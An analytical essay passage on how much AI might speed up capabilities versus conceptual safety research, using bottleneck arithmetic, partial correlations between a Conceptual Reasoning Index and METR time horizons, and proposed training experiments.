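If experiments take up 80% of a project and AI makes them ten times faster, the whole project speeds up by a factor of 1 / (0.2 + 0.08), or about 3.6. A ten-month project then takes 2.8 months, two of them on the part that AI didn't speed up. Even if experiments took no time, the factor would be only 5.

The answer depends on what people do with the time they save. In a team of ten, two people might do the conceptual part and eight the rest. If the eight can't do conceptual work, the two remain fully occupied, so the team finishes no more projects per year than before, although each one takes less time. The factor of 3.6 applies only if people can move freely between the two kinds of work.

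People can also change the work itself, and might run ten times as many experiments for each idea. Economists often model partly interchangeable inputs by raising each to a power and multiplying the results. If the powers are 0.2 for conceptual effort and 0.8 for experimental effort, output grows to 10^0.8, or about 6.3, times its original level. If experiments could fully replace thinking, people could spend all their time on them and output would grow tenfold. Full replacement is plausible for some questions, such as those that a long argument couldn't settle but a quick test can. But extra experiments won't decide whether a definition of corrigibility captures what developers want, so the gain on that question would stay closer to 3.6 times, or below it.

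Speed-ups are also hard to measure because people redirect their effort to tasks that AI does well. In a survey of how people use AI, METR (2026) separated gains in speed from gains in value. Someone may report a large speed-up on tasks that nobody would otherwise have bothered to do. A researcher who writes ten more analysis scripts hasn't necessarily come closer to a good definition.

Cotra uses similar reasoning in the other direction, to estimate how much AI must be helping Anthropic's researchers. Capability depends on computing power as well as algorithms, so doubling the overall rate of progress requires algorithms to improve two to three times as fast. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If labour and experiments matter equally, labour has to speed up by the square of that factor, or four to nine times. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, which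 raises the estimate to about ten times. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve. Estimates of this kind are contentious. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* considers even a fourfold speed-up of all activities very unlikely for Mythos. Linch (2026), in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research*, illustrates why faster thinking doesn't speed up research proportionally with the example of physicists at Los Alamos, who would not have built the atomic bomb in half the time if they had thought twice as fast.

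A forecaster can't get the value of s in the formula from the time horizon alone. According to METR's January note, they would also have to measure how long people spend prompting an AI system, waiting for it, checking its output and doing the rest of the work themselves. Doubling the horizon doesn't double the share of work that people can hand over, because the remaining failures tend to be more complicated and take longer to fix. In conceptual work, checking is likely to take up a large part of the total time.

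### Why the correlation settles little

The logarithm of the time horizon has risen roughly in a straight line, and so has the Conceptual Reasoning Index since late 2024. Any two quantities that rise this way will correlate strongly, whether or not they are related. *METR Time Horizons* notes that time horizons, the effective computing power behind AI models and AI companies' revenue had all been growing about tenfold a year. It treats this as a bit suspicious but probably a coincidence. Revenue would therefore correlate with scores on philosophical arguments nearly as well as time horizons do.

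If the scatter around two trends is unrelated, the correlation between the measures is the product of each one's correlation with time. Suppose both correlate with release date at 0.95. They will then correlate with each other at about 0.90, even if a model's skill at software has no bearing on its skill at argument. To remove the shared trend, a statistician calculates the partial correlation:

(r_xy − r_xt × r_yt) / √((1 − r_xt²)(1 − r_yt²))

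Here x and y are the two measures and t is the release date. If the plain correlation is 0.90, the partial correlation is about zero. If it is 0.95, the partial correlation is 0.49. These values are invented, but they show that a small change in the plain correlation can shift the partial correlation from none to substantial. Epoch AI's average of 0.73 has the same weakness as evidence for a general ability.

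If the Conceptual Reasoning Index and other measures of capability changed pace at the same time, that would be more informative than if they had the same slope. Epoch AI found that three measures of capability, including METR's, fit best as two separate lines. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, brought a one-off jump and then progress two to three times as fast. The first of them appeared in September 2024, shortly before the index began its steady rise. The timing suggests a shared change of pace, but a forecaster would need a good estimate of the index's earlier growth to conclude that there was one.

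METR's estimate for Anthropic gives a second date to check, October 2025. If capabilities have improved twice as fast since then and one ability drives everything, the index should have steepened too. But in August, Cooper and colleagues still described its growth as roughly linear. This is only weak evidence against the first position, because METR's estimate includes models that Anthropic hasn't released. Among public models, the Epoch Capabilities Index has also risen in a straight line since September 2024, at 14 points a year. And TasteVal shows that whether a trend bends can depend on the scale.

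### Two better tests

The partial correlation measures whether models that are unusually good at checkable tasks for their release date are also unusually good at conceptual ones. In published scores, Claude Fable 5, Muse Spark 1.2 and Gemini 3.6 Flash are each their company's best model on many outside benchmarks but not on the Conceptual Reasoning Index. This suggests that a single ability doesn't determine every score. However, Cooper and colleagues added these three models to their chart because they were exceptions, so these cases don't show how often the index and outside benchmarks rank models the same way.

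Anyone can run a fuller version, since Epoch AI publishes scores on LMCA, the index's main component, as well as its own capabilities index. The sample is the main limitation. With 20 models, a partial correlation below about 0.45 would be hard to tell from zero, and models from the same developer aren't independent. Even a strong result could have another explanation, because a company that spends more on a model may improve its coding and its reasoning about philosophy by separate means.

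An experiment could rule that out. Researchers would train a copy of a model only on automatically scored mathematics and code, then compare how well the copy and the original judge conceptual arguments. A second copy, trained equally long on something else, would show how much of any change comes from extra training in general. The mathematics and code training should raise the LMCA score noticeably if the first position is right, but barely change it if the trend only predicts when models will be able to do checkable work.

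Measuring models' conceptual ability is already practical. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) used LMCA to test models trained for an unrelated purpose. The models rated 747 human-written critiques, and their ratings were compared with an expert's. The closest evidence on the effects of training on checkable tasks is still the inconclusive comparison of Claude models with and without extended thinking.

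### What depends on the answer

If conceptual skill follows the trend with a short lag, AI could help define and assess safety soon after it automates the rest of AI development. If it doesn't, capabilities research may speed up well before conceptual safety research does. Lifland and colleagues think companies are not on track to align a Superhuman AI Researcher, and that using a misaligned one to improve AI further would be extremely dangerous. They want an industry-wide pause, or at least a much slower pace.

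The bottleneck formula shows how large the difference could become. Suppose, for illustration, that 95% of capabilities research and 60% of safety research is checkable. If AI makes all checkable work ten times faster, capabilities research speeds up 6.9 times and safety research 2.2 times. A safety programme that used to take five years would take 2.3, but in that time developers would complete capabilities research that used to take 16 years. Limited computing power would slow both, and probably capabilities research more.

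Cooper and colleagues propose to narrow the gap by selectively improving the skills that safety work needs. They argue that once models can do this work as well as human experts, AI might produce far more of it than people do unaided. How early that happens relative to dangerous capabilities would then matter a great deal. They say on the index's LessWrong page that they still plan to publish a proper argument for this kind of work.

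Better conceptual reasoning would help capabilities researchers too, for instance in choosing what to try next, but in the illustrative example it helps safety research more, because conceptual work takes up more of safety research's remaining time. Doubling the speed of all conceptual work raises the speedup factor for safety research from 2.2 to 3.8, a gain of 77%, and for capabilities research from 6.9 to 8.3, a gain of 21%. The advantage would shrink if capabilities research depended more on conceptual insight than the example assumes, or if the new skill mostly helped models write persuasive arguments that people can't check.

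The first position only weakens the case for selective training. Even if conceptual skill would arrive anyway after 18 months, training that brought it six months sooner would still be valuable in a year when AI development is moving at twice its old speed. The second position makes the case much stronger, because progress on checkable tasks would then never supply the missing skill.
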